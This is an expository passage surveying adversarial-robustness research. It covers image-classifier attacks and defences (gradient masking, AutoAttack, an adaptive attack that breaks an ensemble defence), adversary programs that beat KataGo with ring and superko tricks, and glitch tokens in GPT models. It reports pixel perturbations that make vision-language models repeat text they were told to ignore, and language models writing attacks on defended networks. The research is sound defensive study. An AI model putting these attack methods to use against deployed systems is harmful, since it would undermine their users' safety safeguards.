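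1. The program takes a batch of images and adds a random perturbation within the limit to each.
2. It runs the iterated gradient search on these images for ten steps of 2/255 each.
3. It gives the altered images their original labels, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights to lower the error.

The weights have changed, so the old perturbations may no longer work, and the program has to search for new ones for the next batch. As a result, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

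The two-pixel toy network shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Its score was 0.5x₁ − 0.4x₂, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.9ε. If ε is 3, the attacker can lower the score by 2.7, which is enough to make the network misclassify an image that scores 2. In general, changing a pixel with weight w can lower the score by up to ε|w|. If the pixel favours the correct label by less than ε on average, the attacker can more than cancel its contribution, so adversarial training pushes its weight toward zero. The weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are like this.

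Many later networks use a 2019 variant called TRADES. Its training error has two parts, which measure how wrong the network's answer to the original image is and how much that answer changes when the image is altered. A number β sets the weight of the second part.

Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classifies 87.14% of unaltered images and 44.04% of images altered by the attacks RobustBench uses today. Adversarial training therefore removed close to half of the failures but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

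### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers have also proposed many defences that need less computation, and most looked much stronger in their first tests than they were. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, any measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it.

A defence can make a search for adversarial examples fail without removing any of them. Suppose an engineer multiplies all of a trained network's scores by 1,000. The highest score stays the highest, so the network gives the same answers as before, including the wrong ones. But if the correct label used to lead by 2, it now leads by 2,000, and the next label's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual error is then also zero, so a search that follows the gradient doesn't move. A careless tester would conclude that the network had become robust.

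*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient masking, where the gradient at an image does not usefully point toward the nearest adversarial examples. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had warned of the problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. If one component blocks the gradient, the attacker can compute the gradient through a smoother substitute. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

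In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed how little it can take to break a defence. The example was a defence from a leading computer security conference, whose network was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the attack that came with the defence on a small set of images, accuracy rose to 100%, presumably because the attack was searching in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

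Carlini found the pattern worrying because image classifiers ought to be easy to check. Anyone who can use gradients to train a network can also use them to attack it, but nobody can find bugs in ordinary software that way. Researchers had written about 9,000 papers on the subject by then, and reviewers at good conferences still accepted defences that failed within minutes.

### A standard attack

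To make scores comparable, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks in 2020 in a program called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the variety of the attacks, to automatic checks that each search has run long enough, and to fixed settings, which leave a defender no chance to choose weak ones. The four are:

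- Auto-PGD, a gradient search that adjusts its own step size
- a second version of Auto-PGD, which aims at particular wrong labels and measures error by a ratio of differences between scores, so that multiplying all scores by 1,000 has no effect on it
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that leads to a different label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient and so still works when a defence hides it

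AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported for almost every defence in a large comparison.

Standard attacks can still miss blind spots, so *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, restricts which defences can join its leaderboard. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and run no search of its own while answering. *RobustBench* also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Three entries show why this is necessary. In each, researchers added a component to an adversarially trained network that was already on the leaderboard.

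| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A block that solves a differential equation, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the activity of a network's units. All three additions improved robustness as measured by AutoAttack, but under an adaptive attack, each combined network scored lower than the network it was built on. To attack the network with the differential equation block, the attackers reused perturbations they had found on the original network, and many of them still worked.

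### A defence inspired by eye movements

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence with better evidence behind it than most. It started from the observation that people never see an object as one fixed grid of pixels, because the eye constantly makes tiny involuntary movements and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The network therefore receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.

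The defence also uses predictions from the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when a perturbation makes a network label a dog as a car, the values in its middle layers still mostly indicate a dog. They attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' scores by a rule called CrossMax. It first adjusts the scores so that no classifier or category dominates, and then takes the median or another middle-ranking score for each category. If an attacker adds 50 to one of ten classifiers' scores for "car", the average rises by 5, which may be enough to change the answer, but the median hardly moves.

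Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on AutoAttack without adversarial training, close to the best networks of the time. With some adversarial training they reported 78%, which would have been a record by about five points. A search for "cat" perturbations against this network produced shapes that people could recognise as parts of a cat. Networks that really are robust have the same property, so this seemed to be good independent evidence of robustness.

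Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and got 61.8% on AutoAttack. They then plotted the network's error around an image and found a surface full of spikes, mostly caused by the random noise, where a gradient search would get stuck. To test the original attack, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images.

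Their own attack used known techniques, which they added one at a time. The percentages come from 100 test images.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Plain gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Searching on a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaging the gradient over repeated runs | 27.5% |
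| Also using more steps, more averaging and a different measure of error | 11.3% |

For each image, they also took the better of this attack and a second team's, which gave 10.9%. The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax during the search, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient. The result also shows that a network can have perturbations that make sense to people and still be easy to fool.

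The first version of the attackers' report also contained a mistake, which Fort found. Its perturbations were up to ten times larger than the limit, because the program ran in stages and measured each stage's changes from the end of the previous stage. The corrected attack still defeats the published defence, but nobody could test the claim of 78%, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the adversarially trained version.

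Language models can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), models wrote their own attacks on defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, reduced one defended network's accuracy from 93% to 0.2%. That defence came from a self-study course, so it was probably easier to break than a typical research defence. No model made any progress against another defence from the same course.

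### How much robustness computing can buy

Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far it could go with larger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 300 million more. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic collections of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error from the resources used:

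L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower E and change B, so the researchers could estimate what would happen if the synthetic images were as good as real ones.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. For language models the usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where D counts pieces of words. Most of the difference arises because a typical network in the study applies each weight about 145 times per image, and the search for perturbations multiplies the number of operations by nine, which gives 6 × 145 × 9, or 7,830.

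With good synthetic images, network size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. Earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that scored 71.59%, about a point above an earlier network with 267 million weights that took the same amount of computing to train. With more computing, their best network reached 73.71%, up from the previous record of 71%.

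The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the level estimated for people, even with perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. By the compute formula, sorting icon-sized pictures into ten categories this accurately would require a network with about ten trillion weights and about ten trillion training images.

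These predictions extrapolate the formula far beyond the record network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations, a billionth of the predicted amount. All the networks also belonged to one family of convolutional designs, called WideResNets, and a better design or training method would have its own constants. The estimate is a strong reason not to rely on scale alone with the methods of 2024, but it is weak evidence about what other methods could achieve.

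### Attacked images that people also get wrong

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. On average, they labelled 64% of the altered images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. If people also labelled correctly the 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%.

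The team also asked GPT-4 to label the altered images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers were correct, or if one person was correct with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had effectively turned the image into a picture of something else. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to them. In the rest, no object was clear. Other researchers had already used adversarially trained networks to change what people report seeing, but they made larger changes for that purpose. Here it happened by accident, with changes within the limit of a standard test.

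An adversarial example is supposed to be an input that a person still judges correctly, so more than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were not on valid adversarial examples. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy is 79.49% for the network, up from 73.71%, and 96.46% for humans. This narrows the gap, but the network still fails on about one in five of the valid images.

To score 100% on the original test, a network would have to answer "horse" for pictures in which people see a different animal. That would be excessive invariance, which Jacobsen had already found in networks trained to resist small perturbations. In preliminary checks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the search during training can also produce invalid images.

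The human figure of 90% is less reliable than it looks, however. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and they also got about a tenth of the unaltered originals wrong, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. More importantly, the attack was aimed at the network, and nobody searched for the perturbations that would most confuse a person, so the figure does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks. The share of invalid images also depends on the network attacked, not just on the 8/255 limit. Perturbations against an ordinary network mostly look like faint noise and would probably reduce human accuracy far less. The match between the human score and the predicted plateau may therefore be partly a coincidence.

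### Slow progress and its price

The table shows how the best results on the standard challenge have changed. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or a stronger evaluation.

| Year | What was new | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with a search of several steps | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
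| 2020 | Larger networks and additional photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a better balance of size and data | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | A self-attention network | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2017 and 2020 but by only 9 over the next five years. The 2025 result is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Self-attention networks had done badly on CIFAR-10 because they need a lot of data, and synthetic images supplied it. Wu and colleagues' network is not on the leaderboard. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first there when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings.

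The group that estimated 10³⁰ operations has not replaced that figure with a lower one. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) cite it as a sign that the field needs a different approach, and they tried giving models more computation when they answer. Earlier results with images were discouraging. Perturbed photographs fooled a version of OpenAI's o1 46% of the time, and still 39% when it reasoned for longer.

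McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only a model that can still interpret the altered image. They told three LLaVA-type models, with different amounts of adversarial training, to ignore some text in a picture. An attacker then changed the pixels to make the models repeat that text. The instruction did not help the model without adversarial training, made little difference to the one with a moderate amount, and made the one with the most much harder to attack. In another test, the attacker tried to make the models call a football a cube. Noise was enough to fool the ordinary model, but to fool the most robust one, the attacker had to give the ball a cube-like shape. Extra computing at answer time seems to add to the protection from adversarial training, but cannot yet replace it.

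Robust networks also make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 networks trained for the standard challenge with ordinary networks. On unaltered images, the robust networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For the ten most robust, the gap to the best classifier was about 6 points. A gap of that size means many times more errors, because the best ordinary classifier mislabels only 0.5% of unaltered images. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues mislabels 6.3%, about twelve times as many.

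Part of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in TRADES, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. Their best network improved on earlier ones in both kinds of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks require a trade-off between the two, but these networks had evidently not reached such a limit on CIFAR-10.

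### Other kinds of change

Adversarial training within the 8/255 limit helps somewhat against ordinary damage to images, such as noise and blur. Croce and colleagues report that it raises average accuracy across a standard set of such corruptions. But on 1,000 test images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. One proposed explanation is that adversarial training makes networks ignore fine patterns and depend more on coarse ones, which fog disturbs by changing brightness and contrast smoothly over large areas.

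Robustness on images close to photographs is also a poor predictor of how a network handles images far from them, as Reznik and colleagues found with images designed to make robust networks disagree. When Salvatore and colleagues started their search from random noise, the resulting images began to look like the right object only with the most robust networks, and only for a few categories.

An attacker can also change a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them a little. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) let the attacker change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image to any colour. Two networks that get about 56% right in the standard challenge got less than 10% right under this attack. The new attack is larger by some measures. With colour values between 0 and 1, the standard limit allows a perturbation with a total length of at most 1.7, while 20 completely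 changed pixels can reach 7.7. But those pixels cover only 2% of the picture, and a person could probably still recognise most of the objects.

Engineers can also train a network to resist this attack, which changes a limited number of pixels. One network trained this way still classified about a third of the images correctly when attacked. Several weaker attacks left its accuracy at about 75%, so testing with only those would have made it seem more than twice as robust as it was.

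## Superhuman Go programs beaten by simple strategies

In 2022, a team of researchers trained a small Go program that loses to beginners but wins nearly every game against KataGo, then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. This was surprising because robustness seems easier to achieve in Go than in image recognition. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, pointed out that the best Go programs play far better than any person, whereas image classifiers have struggled to surpass people. An attacker in Go can also make only legal moves, and cannot alter thousands of colour values at once as in a photograph. Making a Go program harder to beat makes it better at the game, so robustness need not reduce accuracy.

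### Captures, networks and search

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can play only one stone at a time. Players call a group dead if it can no longer avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

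KataGo's network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned both from tens of millions of games against itself. Before each move, KataGo also searches, building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of this kind is a visit. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

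V + α · p · √N / (1 + n).

Here V is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it so far, N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search does the same from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

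Both V and p come from the network, so its errors can affect the search. Suppose α is 1 and the move with the highest p, 0.5, has received 199 of 400 visits. Its second term is 0.5 × 20 / 200, or 0.05. A move that would rescue a threatened group but has a p of only 0.001 gets 0.02, even if the search has never tried it. The search will leave that move untried unless its V is high enough to make up the difference.

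KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and gets stronger with more search visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that it overtakes the best human players at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above the top player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games between them.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

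Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute a gradient. They therefore looked for a weakness by training a second Go program, the adversary, which played repeatedly against one frozen version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary's network had about a million weights, compared with 47 million for the victim's.

The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, but only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When KataGo searches ahead, it models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. The adversary's search instead drew the victim's replies from the output of KataGo's network, without simulating the victim's own search. This underestimates a victim that searches, but running its full search at each of its turns would have been far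 too slow.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. It therefore played early, weak versions first and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

The first weakness this process found was that KataGo passed too early. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's much larger territory. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, territory with enemy stones in it does not count until its owner captures them. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. KataGo's network had estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits per move. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule against passing too early, then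 repeated the process against the protected program. This time they also increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### A ring of stones

The second search took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, a data-centre chip, or about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The resulting adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and the passing rule made little difference. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

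In one typical game, the adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one corner that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually formed a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the ring. KataGo had many chances to save its stones, and Wang and colleagues think a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. At move 189 the adversary made the capture unavoidable, so KataGo lost the game.

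In these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until late, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary plays at a novice level against humans. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it earned a novice rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo.

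### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play above human level. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies.

People can use the attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else was running. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move too, and other players have since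 used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. Once it was known, people could learn to exploit it from a few game records.

### Inside the network

To test whether the ring itself causes the misjudgement, the researchers took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour or place of one or two stones. Who was ahead, the best next moves and the safety of every group stayed essentially the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

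The researchers then compared the network's internal values for each pair of positions. Each layer of KataGo has 256 channels, and each channel holds one value for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the entire board when the ring was broken. The same channels stood out in other pairs, though more faintly when the ring was safe from capture, and not at all when the ring was already broken and the swap did not affect it. A later version of KataGo, trained on ring positions, also differed from the older one in these channels. However, the misjudgement may start before layer 26, because the two versions clearly diverge by about layer 21.

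David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a reason in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. It might learn to judge whether a group is alive by passing information along the group's stones, which could go wrong when the stones form a ring and the information returns to where it started. Judging rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Correcting such a rare error would therefore do little to improve the network's results in training, as with the overturned buses.

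### Training KataGo on known attacks

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a ring was already forming, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. After five months, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

This protection failed once the adversary trained again. Tseng and colleagues tested the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for a year. Fine-tuning the adversary against this version raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The adversary still built rings, but now with nearly the same shape inside each one.

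In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training games. The fine-tuned adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at the same level of search. Pelrine learned this version too and used it to beat the December 2023 program on the third attempt.

One adversary found something unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues had started it from an early stage of the original adversary, before that program had discovered the ring attack, to encourage it to explore. It learned to set up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. This gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board:

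1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, where the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones.
3. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but this would recreate the position from before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary fills the gap and gains a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life inside KataGo's territory.

The gift would not help KataGo even without the superko rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

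Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against KataGo without search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, suggests that attempts at 256 and 512 visits may have failed because a person cannot balance the rest of the board precisely enough. KataGo has to search the relevant part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find the adversary's reply.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

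Tseng and colleagues next turned this exchange into a training procedure. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, and then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The nine defences took 282 chip-days of computation in total, far less than the 5,114 chip-days for the nine attacks.

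The final victim beat all the adversaries it had trained against in most games when it used at least 16 visits. To test whether it had learned anything more general, the researchers trained a new adversary from the same early stage as the gift attack, without access to any of the intermediate victims. The new adversary won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the victim.

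The new adversary also used rings. It let the victim build them partly out of bamboo joints, a shape that normally connects stones securely, and left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. At the end it threatened to cut one of the joints. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of the exposed stones, but it protected the joint instead, which used up a liberty and let the adversary capture the whole ring.

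### A different kind of network

If Wu's explanation is right, a network that can relate distant points directly might evaluate rings better. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses self-attention, and trained it from scratch through self-play. At 65,536 visits per move, the new system won two of three games against professionals.

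The transformer-based program had the same blind spot. A fine-tuned adversary won 78% of games against it at that level of search. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers also constructed a ring position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly lowered White's chance to 1.7%.

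A network can therefore have the blind spot without being convolutional, although a transformer with more than this one's 16 layers might do better. According to Tseng and colleagues, another team's hybrid of the two designs resisted known ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but not completely.

### How much more search helps

The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the victim. A dash means the researchers did not state a figure. The last column gives the computing used to train each adversary as a percentage of that used to train the program it attacked. Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo than Wang and colleagues had, so the figure for the original attack is 10% here instead of 14%.

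| Program attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
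| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's adversary had the largest share because its total includes the training of the original adversary, which it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuning alone took less computing than training the transformer did.

Search helps Go programs resist these attacks, and it nearly stops some of them. To examine why, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while searching with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

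An adversary can compensate for deeper search by setting traps that take longer to close. In games against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, KataGo's last chance came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. For the adversary that had trained against much deeper search, the average was 8.4 moves in games where KataGo had 10 million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

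### Removed, narrowed or moved

Each defence stopped the attack it had trained on and seems to have narrowed the blind spot. New adversaries needed more training for each gain in win rate, and one settled on a single inner shape, presumably because few others still worked.

There is less evidence that training created new weaknesses while removing old ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their adversary against a defended KataGo, the adversary's win rate against the undefended program fell from 97% to 56%, but this could mean only that the adversary had specialised. Trying new attacks on older networks is a better test. Several of them worked, so these weaknesses had evidently existed before anyone found them. The adversary with the larger rings also beat versions of KataGo older than the one it had trained against, and in the nine rounds each adversary generally beat all the earlier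 victims. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too.

People see all the ring attacks as variations on one trick, which they can answer in much the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. An amateur who knows this can defend successfully almost every time. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained on a different set of ring positions, but the ninth adversary also won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits, so the two defences shared some weaknesses.

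Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close these gaps, because defending against a known attack takes few resources. They did not test the larger KataGo networks that Wu began releasing in May 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence of flaws in self-taught programs. It also notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a common pattern that beginners learn, but it does not report new attacks.

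### Whether self-play is to blame

After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that trains against itself plays only opponents that share its blind spots. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, neither loses by leaving one undefended, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The program can then learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly outside them.

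Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so the fault would lie in how practical training differs from them. Tseng and colleagues did not compare self-play with another way of training a strong Go program, and they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in the board game Stratego.

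*GARIP* (2026) compared such methods in simpler test games. Much like the Go researchers, it measured robustness by freezing each program and training a fresh opponent to beat it. In the Coin Game, a standard two-player test, the programs that were hardest to exploit had trained with a moving reference, a changing earlier strategy that limits each update. But in a board game, programs trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit, and the fresh opponent won only 25% of the time. *GARIP* attributes this to the lack of rock-paper-scissors cycles in that game. Self-play therefore does not always make a program easy to exploit, though results from simpler games may not carry over to Go.

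### What "superhuman" means

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to the program AlphaGo, calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". After Pelrine's wins, people began to dispute whether the programs were superhuman. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attacks, told Scientific American that his team had started calling them "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

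Tseng and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called human robustness. A program meets it if there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over the decision without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. The ring attack makes KataGo fail this test, even though it would beat the same person in almost every ordinary game.

The transformer and a small convolutional program lost more often to the original adversary as they trained and became better at Go. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar with a very early version of KataGo. The adversary's win rate against this version fell during part of its training, while it was learning to beat stronger ones. The weak version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

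The adversaries had trained mainly to beat strong networks, so they may have missed other weaknesses in the early versions. A fairer comparison would train a new adversary against each version, with the same amount of computing for each.

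## Easy questions that the strongest language models get wrong

Finding KataGo's trouble with rings took a specially trained opponent and thousands of chip-days of computing. People have found many blind spots of language models with less effort, by typing a simple request and getting an odd answer. Some of the oddest answers came when people asked a model to repeat a single word, and researchers now understand why models gave them.

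### Tokens that training left out

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large collection of text by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of neighbouring fragments until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers from random starting values.

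*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports the chance discovery of tokens for which this had gone wrong. Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. They expected a typical member but kept finding the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

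When asked to repeat the strings, ChatGPT returned "distribute" for "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for "TheNitromeFan". An older GPT-3 model answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and "guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT failed on 374 of those. They considered 241 merely confusing. For example, ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics", presumably because the fragment hardly ever appears alone. The other 133 or so caused the strange replies. By mid-February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, but its older models still misbehaved.

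In the comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upward together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, so their usernames appeared often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to become tokens. OpenAI probably filtered out such comments before training the model, so those tokens almost never appeared in its training data. One reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, as in the reply "182", so a few of the comments may have remained in the training data.

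The arithmetic of training explains why unused tokens end up close together. To choose the next token, a model computes a vector h from the text so far and gives each token i the score uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is that token's output vector. A training step changes uᵢ by

−η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h.

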